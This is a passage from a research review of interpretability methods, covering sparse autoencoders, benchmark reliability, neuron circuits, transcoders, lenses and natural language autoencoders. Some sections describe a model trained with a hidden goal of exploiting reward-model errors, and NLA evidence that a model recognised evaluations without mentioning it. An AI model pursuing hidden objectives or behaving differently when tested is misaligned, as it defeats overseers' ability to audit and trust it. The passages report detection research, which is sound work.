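They also suggest that normal SAEs may be "lazy", reducing their loss with small adjustments to nearly random directions. In one run, the explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, while most directions were still close to where they started. This probably doesn't describe finished dictionaries. If two latents from different seeds each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, and both leaned towards the same feature, their similarity to each other would be at most about $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Paulo and Belrose found that 30 to 42 percent of latents had a partner in another run with a similarity of at least 0.7, so at least those latents must have moved far from their starting directions.

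### Testing the tests

Most papers that propose a new type of SAE rely on SAEBench, a public collection of tests that includes detection, label scores and RAVEL. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures by repeating each evaluation on the same dictionary, following the scores during training, and checking them against SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known.

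Two tests did badly: spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as texts in which all the doctors are men. It then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents for one category, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms the probe for that category more than the probes for others. When Chanin ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained, which would mean that untrained dictionaries are better. On the synthetic data, he built a perfect dictionary out of the true features. With the usual ten latents ablated, it scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries, and targeted probe perturbation scores did not correlate with feature recovery.

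Detecting a concept from a few latents was a better indicator of feature recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for one latent and 0.76 for four. But with 16 latents, nearly every dictionary detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, even though the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test can therefore be used to identify a bad dictionary, but not to distinguish a decent one from a very good one.

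Random variation also limits the tests. On a Gemma Scope dictionary, scores from two single evaluations of detection from one latent have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be trusted. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder and their normal SAE was 0.029. They averaged over three runs, which helps, but a version of the test with 113 datasets instead of 5 can distinguish scores that differ by 0.004.

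Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka dictionary designs with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably separated the designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different design scored best with each seed. If a researcher trains each design only once, the top score may be due to the seed rather than the design.

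### Known concepts: probes do better

Researchers can also test whether SAEs help with a practical task, which doesn't require knowing the true features. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. According to Chanin, the SAE classifiers did worse when training examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. One might have expected a short list of meaningful latents to help in these conditions.

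Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results that year on a safety-relevant probing task and announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority, though it still released Gemma Scope 2 in December. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that steering with SAE latents worked less well than either prompting or adding the average difference between activations with and without a concept.

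These results are a good reason to use the simpler method for detecting or steering a concept that can already be named. They are weaker evidence about whether latents are features, because the probe gets labels and the SAE doesn't. SynthSAEBench shows the same gap (0.974 against 0.88) on data where every concept is a single true direction. A dictionary that loses to a probe is imperfect, but it may still have found some features.

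### Unknown concepts: the case for discovery

Probes can't find a concept that nobody has thought to label, so Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts instead of acting on known ones. On this view, the comparison with logistic regression tests SAEs on a task they aren't meant for. A latent only has to suggest a hypothesis, which someone can then check with labels, a probe or an experiment. A misleading latent wastes some time, which is less harmful than missing a concept that nobody then thinks to investigate.

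Such a method should then be compared with other methods that work without labels. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, using DINOv3, a vision model that splits an image into patches and computes a vector for each. They trained dictionaries without labels and looked for latents that matched categories people had marked in the images, such as "person" or "toilet". They counted a category as found if its best latent had an average precision of at least 0.3.

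A plain SAE found 26 percent of the categories, and a Matryoshka SAE with a TopK rule found 58 percent. Principal component analysis, which lists the directions of greatest variation, and a matrix factorisation method each found 8 percent. Clustering found 3 percent. The comparison favours the SAEs somewhat, because principal component analysis can't offer more components than there are dimensions, while an SAE with 16,384 latents has many more chances to match a category. But clustering did worst even with 16,384 clusters. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder would be a useful addition to the comparison.

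The choice of model made a large difference. With another vision model, Perception Encoder, the same kind of SAE found only 9 percent of the categories. When a dictionary lacks a concept, the reason may be that the model doesn't represent it in a form that an SAE can pick out.

Beattie and colleagues then turned to biology. A dictionary trained on 56,300 photographs of fish had a matching latent for 7 of 10 body parts, and common parts matched much better than rare ones. For butterflies, they tried to narrow thousands of latents down to a few worth an expert's time. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are different species that mimic each other's wing patterns, with subspecies that look almost identical. The team gave each latent a selectivity score,

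$$2\left|\,P(\text{higher on } \textit{erato} \text{ than on } \textit{melpomene}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $P$ is the probability for one random image of each, taking the latent's strongest activation anywhere in the image. The score is 0 if the latent can't tell the two apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

A butterfly expert on the team examined the five highest-scoring latents for each of three mimic pairs. For each pair, three to five of the latents, including the top one, matched traits that biologists use to tell the species apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. One latent's strongest "*melpomene*" image turned out to be a mislabelled *erato*.

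The ranking used species labels but no trait descriptions, so this comes close to real discovery. It is still rediscovery, as Beattie and colleagues stress, and the expert who recognised the traits was an author who knew what to look for. A latent for a trait unknown to biology would have looked to that expert like one of the failures. The weakness on rare body parts matters more for discovery than for most uses, because unknown concepts are probably rare. The dictionaries in the synthetic tests also missed nearly all of the rare features.

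For language models, the best-known example of discovery is an auditing game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the reward models that developers use to train assistants. Four teams who knew nothing about the goal then investigated the model, and three uncovered it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, but also attacks on the model's behaviour and searches through its training data.

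This game is closer to the intended use than any benchmark score, because the investigators didn't know what they were looking for and someone else could check their answer. But it involved only one model with one planted goal, and the mix of methods makes it hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed. A repeat could give some teams a normal autoencoder and others one with a frozen random decoder, without telling them which.

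## Neurons and other units taken from the network's own computation

The latents of a sparse autoencoder belong to a second network, which researchers train to reconstruct activation vectors, so the latents depend partly on how they train it. An alternative is to use units from the language model's own computation, most obviously the neurons in its MLP layers. Two newer methods, transcoders and parameter decomposition, still require training, but the goal is to match what the model does to a vector instead of reconstructing the vector.

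In models such as Llama and Qwen, neuron $i$ of an MLP layer computes

$$h_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream after normalisation, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The layer then adds

$$m = \sum_i h_i w_i$$

to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is the direction in which neuron $i$ writes. This has the same form as a dictionary's reconstruction, but it is exact and nobody has to train it. Two teams studying the same model will also always get the same neurons.

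A list of active neurons is long, though. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons, and nearly all have nonzero activation on any given token. Neurons are therefore useful for listing features only if few matter on a given token and people can work out what each one does.

### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied the neurons of InceptionV1, an image model from Google. Many were understandable, such as detectors for curves and dog heads. But one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes them as an obstacle to this line of work.

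*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several stranger neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in another image model, ResNet50, including one for lipstick and wild boars and another for hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers.

The usual explanation was superposition. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates it with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so anyone studying neuron 1 alone would find that it responds to both cats and chairs.

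Neurons in language models looked harder to label. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They used simulation scoring, which tests how well a label predicts a neuron's activation on each token, and only 1.7 percent of the labels scored above 0.7. Most researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. They tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They define $s$ as the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verbs.

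The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on $s$, kept the top ones as a circuit $C$, and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{s(M \setminus C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model, $M \setminus C$ is the model with only the circuit's neurons set to their averages, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all of them set to their averages. If $s$ is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit alone, 0.2 without the circuit and 0 with everything averaged, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0, so a low completeness score is good.

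About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron separately at each token, came close to perfect on both measures. Circuits built from Llama Scope's latents for MLP outputs were about as sparse.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, partly because they wrongly treated the coordinates of $m$, the vector that the layer writes, as the neurons, instead of the activations $h_i$. Circuits made from the coordinates of $m$ had to be about 100 times larger. Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment about changing coordinates predicts a gap in this direction.

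A better way of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap. To first order, a neuron's effect is

$$(h - h')\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial h}$$

where $h'$ is its activation on the matching sentence with a singular subject instead of a plural one, or the reverse. The slope changes as one moves between the two sentences, so the older method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps. The new method, called RelP, holds the attention weights and other nonlinear factors at their values for the original sentence. What remains is close to linear, so one slope is enough. Arora and colleagues used this simplification only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

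So only a few neurons matter for agreement, but this doesn't show that each has a single meaning. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could be one of the 200. The researchers also chose the behaviour in advance, so this was a search for the parts behind a known ability, not open-ended discovery.

They came closer to reading off features with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with meaningful automatic labels, which fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had found the same six groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a trained dictionary. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of any group except "state" could change Llama's top answer.

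Across 50 questions of this kind, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Finding the same steps in a different model with different units is good evidence that the steps are real. But someone chose the 23 neurons because their labels made sense, and the other 234 also had large effects. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

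*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups of neurons that support a common computation, without choosing a behaviour first. It found thousands of these groups in Llama 3.1 8B, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 percent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons in one layer, under 1 percent of that layer's neurons, passed tests of being both necessary and sufficient. The method found no such group for the other prompts, so small groups may account for only some of what the model does.

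### "One main job"

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable without a dictionary.

He starts with the cat-and-car neuron, which he now thinks detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to the faces of foxes and to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and reports that round shapes push the neuron's activation in the opposite direction. These extra cases test the explanation on images that didn't prompt it. The V shape less obviously fits the cat legs in the original description.

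Cammarata calls his general explanation recursive generalization. A neuron starts by responding to one pattern and comes to respond to related ones during training. One neuron in a language model responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated things in the same neuron.

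Some apparent mixtures have a single explanation. One neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to base64 strings in web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words when decoded. Cammarata also thinks people look for the wrong kind of meaning in neurons. In a passage that *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes, he writes that he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them as control flow, which lets some signals through and keeps others out.

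In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts neuron *poles*. A neuron's activation in such a model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each pole may respond to different texts. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with small related ones, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. For GPT-2 XL, he estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

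These figures are 40 or 50 times the 1.7 percent from 2023, but the tests were different, so neurons have not necessarily become that much easier to understand. In 2023, a label had to predict the neuron's activations with a correlation above 0.7, which means explaining about half of their variance. A label that explains 40 percent has a correlation of 0.63 and would fail, even though it could reasonably count as a description of the neuron's main function. The people and models writing the labels have also improved, so the share would probably have risen even under the old test.

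A further problem with the 90 percent figure is that a neuron may have two jobs even if each of its poles has only one. If 90 percent of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have one job at each pole. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that the estimates also depend on the chosen thresholds. Measuring the improvement would require running the 2023 scoring on new labels for the same GPT-2 XL neurons.

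### Objections to the essay

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with one meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

It matters a great deal how loose the definition is, because people are good at finding connections. *The Beauty of Something Grown* explains Cammarata's view with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, whose common thread is that Italy produces them all. Such a neuron could exist, but a clever reader could find a thread in many random lists, and a language model could probably find one in more. The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, which one could get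 by mixing the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and counting how often the auditors still report one main job.

Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects is part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A reader could have a correct label for every neuron and still miss the plan. Latents have the same problem, but it is probably worse for neurons, because sparse training favors dictionaries that give common combinations their own entries, and no similar pressure applies to a list of neurons.

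Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and promised a technical companion paper, which should also cover his findings on much larger models such as Kimi K3. That paper had not appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the dispute, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) cites the essay. Until others can check the audits, the percentages are one researcher's estimates. The weaker claim, that many neurons are more understandable than researchers thought, has better support, since Arora and colleagues reached a similar view by a different method.

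### The residual stream has no neurons

Even perfectly labelled neurons would not directly give a list of the features in a residual-stream vector. They describe what an MLP layer computes, while the residual stream is a running total:

$$x^{(12)} = e + \sum_{l=1}^{12} a^{(l)} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} m^{(l)}$$

Here $e$ is the token's starting vector, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer $l$ add. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last sum contains $12 \times 14{,}336$, or 172,032, neuron contributions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A researcher can't recover the strengths from the total and has to record them while the model runs.

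That record also has gaps. In "she sat on the bank", attention may copy information about "sat" into the vector at "bank" that no neuron at "bank" computed. Finding its source would require tracing it back to the neurons at "sat", and perhaps from there to earlier words. Later neurons may also cancel what earlier ones added. A list of neurons therefore only partly describes how the vector was produced, whereas an SAE is meant to list what the vector contains now.

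### Transcoders: imitating a layer

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different target. It reads the vector $x$ that goes into an MLP and predicts the vector $m$ that comes out:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex + b), \qquad \hat{m} = Dz + c$$

Training minimises $\|m - \hat{m}\|^2$ plus a sparsity penalty, so a few active latents have to do the work of thousands of neurons.

This makes it easier to see how features produce one another. Suppose SAEs list the features before and after an MLP. To find out which earlier latents caused a later one, a researcher still has to trace the effect through the MLP's nonlinear functions, and the answer differs from text to text. With transcoders, latent $i$ in one layer writes along $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later layer reads along $e_j$. Apart from the rescaling that comes with normalisation, the direct contribution of the first to the score of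 the second is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

and the dot product is the same for every text. If it is 0.5 and a "Dallas" latent is active at strength 4, it adds 2 to the score of a "Texas" latent. Indirect effects, such as those that go through attention, need separate treatment.

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built cross-layer transcoders in 2025. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, one latent can replace a chain of latents. Lindsey and colleagues used this design to find the six groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

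It isn't clear how much of this requires a trained dictionary. Neurons also read and write along fixed directions, and Arora and colleagues point out that the Anthropic study never ran its gradient-based tracing on neurons for comparison. Transcoders also reproduce the MLP's output imperfectly, and even when they get it right, they may compute it differently from the MLP. If "Dallas" always came with "Texas" in the training text, one latent could write both, even if the MLP computes them separately. The transcoder's output would then be wrong only on text where one appears without the other.

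### Crosscoders: one dictionary for several layers

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, deal with a different problem. A feature can stay in the residual stream for many layers, and 26 separate dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B might each give it a latent. A crosscoder reads several layers at once and rebuilds each of them from the same strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l E^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(l)} = D^{(l)}z + c^{(l)}$$

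Each latent has one strength but a separate direction for each layer, so a feature whose direction changes between layers can still count as one entry. The length of each direction shows how strong the feature is at that layer.

However, an ordinary crosscoder doesn't show how the model computes anything. It can use a later layer's activations to assign features to an earlier layer, where the model had not yet computed them. Despite its similar name, it is closer to an SAE than to a transcoder.

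Researchers can also give a crosscoder the activations of two models, such as a base model and its chat version. A latent whose direction has almost no length in the base model may represent something that chat training added. Julian Minder and colleagues warned in 2025 that the L1 penalty can also produce such latents for features the base model already has. The penalty grows with the length of both directions, so if the base model has the feature only weakly, training may reduce the penalty by shrinking that model's direction to zero. They found that using BatchTopK instead reduced the problem.

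### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition doesn't reconstruct activations at all. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a way to split a network's weights into components that each carry out one piece of its computation. In a later version, stochastic parameter decomposition, every weight matrix becomes a sum of simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

Component $c$ reads its input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. There can be more components than the matrix has dimensions, and a component can involve many neurons.

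Many different sets of components add up to the same $W$, so training also favours components that are unnecessary on most inputs. For each input, a small network gives every component an importance $q_c$ between 0 and 1. The model then runs with each component multiplied by a random number between $q_c$ and 1. Training penalises both changes in the model's output and high importance. A component can therefore get an importance near zero only if removing it, fully or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged. The components with high importance are the active ones for that input.

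Removing a random amount of each component helps detect components that cancel each other out. If two components write opposite vectors, removing both completely doesn't change the output, so a method that only removed components completely could classify both as inactive. Removing 80 percent of one and 30 percent of the other does change the output.

The pentagon example shows how looking at the computation helps. The toy network's first step is $x = Wa$, which can naturally be split into one component for each column of $W$. When features 1 and 3 are present, $x$ alone looks like feature 2. But removing component 2 doesn't change $x$, because $a_2$ is zero, while removing component 1 or 3 does, so the method correctly identifies 1 and 3 as the active components. This works because the input to this step isn't in superposition. The input to a layer inside a language model usually is, so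 the method has to find good reading directions $v_c$.

This definition of an active component also excludes some features that an SAE could find. An SAE could give a latent to a coordinate for French text that no later weight reads, but the component that writes that coordinate would never count as active. This fits the requirement that the model use its features, but the resulting list covers the calculations that matter for one output, not everything the vector encodes.

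Braun and colleagues tested the original method on small networks where they knew the answer. In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, it recovered one component for each feature. The stochastic version is less sensitive to its training settings and handled somewhat larger toy networks. In November 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs adapted the stochastic version to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a small model that continues repeated sequences. In GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, they located components for concepts such as golf and basketball, but finding a few recognisable components is much easier than accounting for every weight in a model. Sparse autoencoders had already been applied to GPT-4, a much larger model, by 2024.

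## Describing an activation in words

Researchers who find a latent, a neuron or a weight component still have to work out what it means. Other methods skip this step because they output text. The simplest rank the words in the model's vocabulary, and the most ambitious train a second language model to write a short description of the activation vector. Such a description is easy to read but harder to check than a latent's label, because it isn't tied to a fixed direction whose activity researchers can compare it with.

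### Ranking the vocabulary

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an activation $x$ from an earlier layer:

$$\text{lens}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x))$$

It works badly in early layers because it assumes that every layer stores information in the same coordinates as the final layer. The similar calculation that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use to label latents has the same problem.

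Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic correct for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measured how a small change to the residual stream at layer $l$ affects the final residual stream at the same position and all later ones. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{(l)}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l x))$$

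This is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose a model stores "cat" along the first coordinate, a later layer copies it to the second, and the unembedding reads "cat" only from the second. For $x = (1, 0)$, the logit lens gives "cat" a score of 0. The J-lens includes the copying step, so (ignoring the normalisation) it gives

$$J x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

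and "cat" scores 1.

The top words are often neither in the prompt nor about to appear. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers the lens showed the next token instead.

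Each token has its own J-lens direction, so these directions form a labeled dictionary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the researchers use sparsity to choose among possible decompositions, as SAEs do. But they found that most of the model's features lie outside what sparse combinations of these directions can express. When they suppressed the part of the activations that these combinations can express, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The J-lens therefore lists what the model is ready to put into words, which is only a small part of what the vector encodes.

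The J-lens also describes an activation one token at a time. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to think of a black hole to answer "event horizon", but the J-lens shows only "black", ranked eighth. Their Concept Lens has the model complete such words into phrases, derives a direction for each phrase, and ranks the phrases by how well they match the activation.

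In tests on 2,400 prompts and five models, the right phrase reached the top ten 36.6 percent of the time with the J-lens, 54.5 percent with a related lens, and 21.7 percent with an earlier method that used a fixed list of phrases. When researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for at least 80 percent of prompts, so the main difficulty is getting the model to propose it. The model sees the original prompt while proposing phrases, so a candidate can come from the text, and only the ranking depends on the activation.

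### Asking a model about an activation

In 2024, two teams tried using a language model to interpret its own activations. Their methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert an activation into a prompt for a description and let the model continue the text. This takes little preparation, but Gong and colleagues warn that familiar word associations can override what the activation contains.

Models describe activations better when they are trained to do so. For LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt fine-tuned a model to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers they knew from the context. In one example, a user asks the assistant for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. Adam Karvonen and colleagues added other training tasks, such as reproducing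 the text just before the activation, and called the resulting models activation oracles.

Unlike a probe, an oracle can answer a new question without a new set of labels. But someone still has to think of the question, and the question can suggest the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. On a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

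Concept decoders put a sparse bottleneck between the activation and the answer. They first reduce the activation to a few learned concepts, and a language model answers questions from those. A reader can therefore see which concepts an answer could have come from. However, the answers also lack anything the concepts leave out, so a concept decoder can miss features just as any other learned dictionary can.

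### Natural language autoencoders

Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to rebuild the activation, but its bottleneck is a passage of English. It needs neither questions nor labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

Two copies of the language model do the work. The verbalizer is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token's embedding, and writes a description $y$ of four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after layer $l$, the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its own activation at the last token into a prediction $R(y)$. The loss is

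$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - R(y)\|^2, \qquad y \sim V(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $V$ is the verbalizer's probability distribution over descriptions and every activation is rescaled to length 1.

The two copies need preparation before they can train on this loss. A model has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word, so its first descriptions are nonsense. In early experiments without this preparation, some runs learned to reconstruct activations from garbled text. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. By the end of the warm start, the pair explains about 30 to 40 percent of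 the variance in the activations.

The main training needs no more summaries. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of activations and sample several descriptions of each.
2. Run the reconstructor on every description and measure the squared error.
3. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions with a smaller error than others of the same activation become more likely.
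4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression, so that it predicts the activations better from these descriptions.

If four descriptions of one vector lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the last description more likely and the first less likely. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. Explained variance grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

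Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions became more informative during training. They had a language model answer questions with known answers, using only the descriptions. Scores improved for all three Claude models they tried, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6's NLA rose from 83 to 86 percent.

### From rabbit to mouse

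The reconstructor turns text into vectors, so researchers can edit a description and see what effect the edit has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually follows with a line ending in "rabbit". Before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times.

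They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout the description. If $y$ is the original and $y'$ the edited version, the difference between their reconstructions is a steering vector:

$$\Delta = R(y') - R(y), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

They added it only at the line break. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or more, making the added vector at least half as long as the activation, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

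The team estimates the success rate at roughly 50 percent. Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6. Replacement worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can translate "mouse instead of rabbit" into a direction that changes the model's behavior. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true. If the description had wrongly mentioned a dog, changing "dog" to "mouse" might still have produced a vector that pushes the model away from rabbits and towards mice. Running this control would show how much the result depends on the description being right.

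For a second edit, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one system prompt token, an edit that does not name the output. Steering with the difference made odd answers more common, and a random vector had less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) proposes a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as if the prompt had mentioned a penalty. The result would then show that the state affects the answer, but not that the state is a belief.

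### Use in audits

NLAs have been most useful for suggesting hypotheses. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began, so the team looked for a fault in the training data. They found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

The team also returned to the model with a hidden objective from the 2025 auditing game, this time with an AI agent as the investigator. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause, the model's knowledge of errors in reward models, without access to the model's training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained the same knowledge. Its descriptions of reward models could have come partly from those weights rather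 than from the activation, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

In a third use, the researchers checked whether Opus 4.6 recognises tests without mentioning it. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested such awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote about it. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that the descriptions could be tracking how artificial a prompt looks, which would also decrease as prompts became more realistic.

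### A false description can earn a high reward

Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split descriptions into single claims and check each one against the source text. Across the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of claims. Some of these could still be correct, since a claim about the model's plans can be true without appearing in the text.

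A reader who saw only one of these same descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96.6 percent of the time, but the descriptions can get details wrong. One text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart. Its description correctly mentions a person's real name, but gives the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Two of these invented surnames resemble the real one, which may be enough to help the reconstructor.

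Claims about the theme of a text are more reliable than claims about its details. For the Opus 4.6 verbalizer, about 64 percent of claims about themes were right, compared with 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens. They also found that deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to tell whether any single claim is true.

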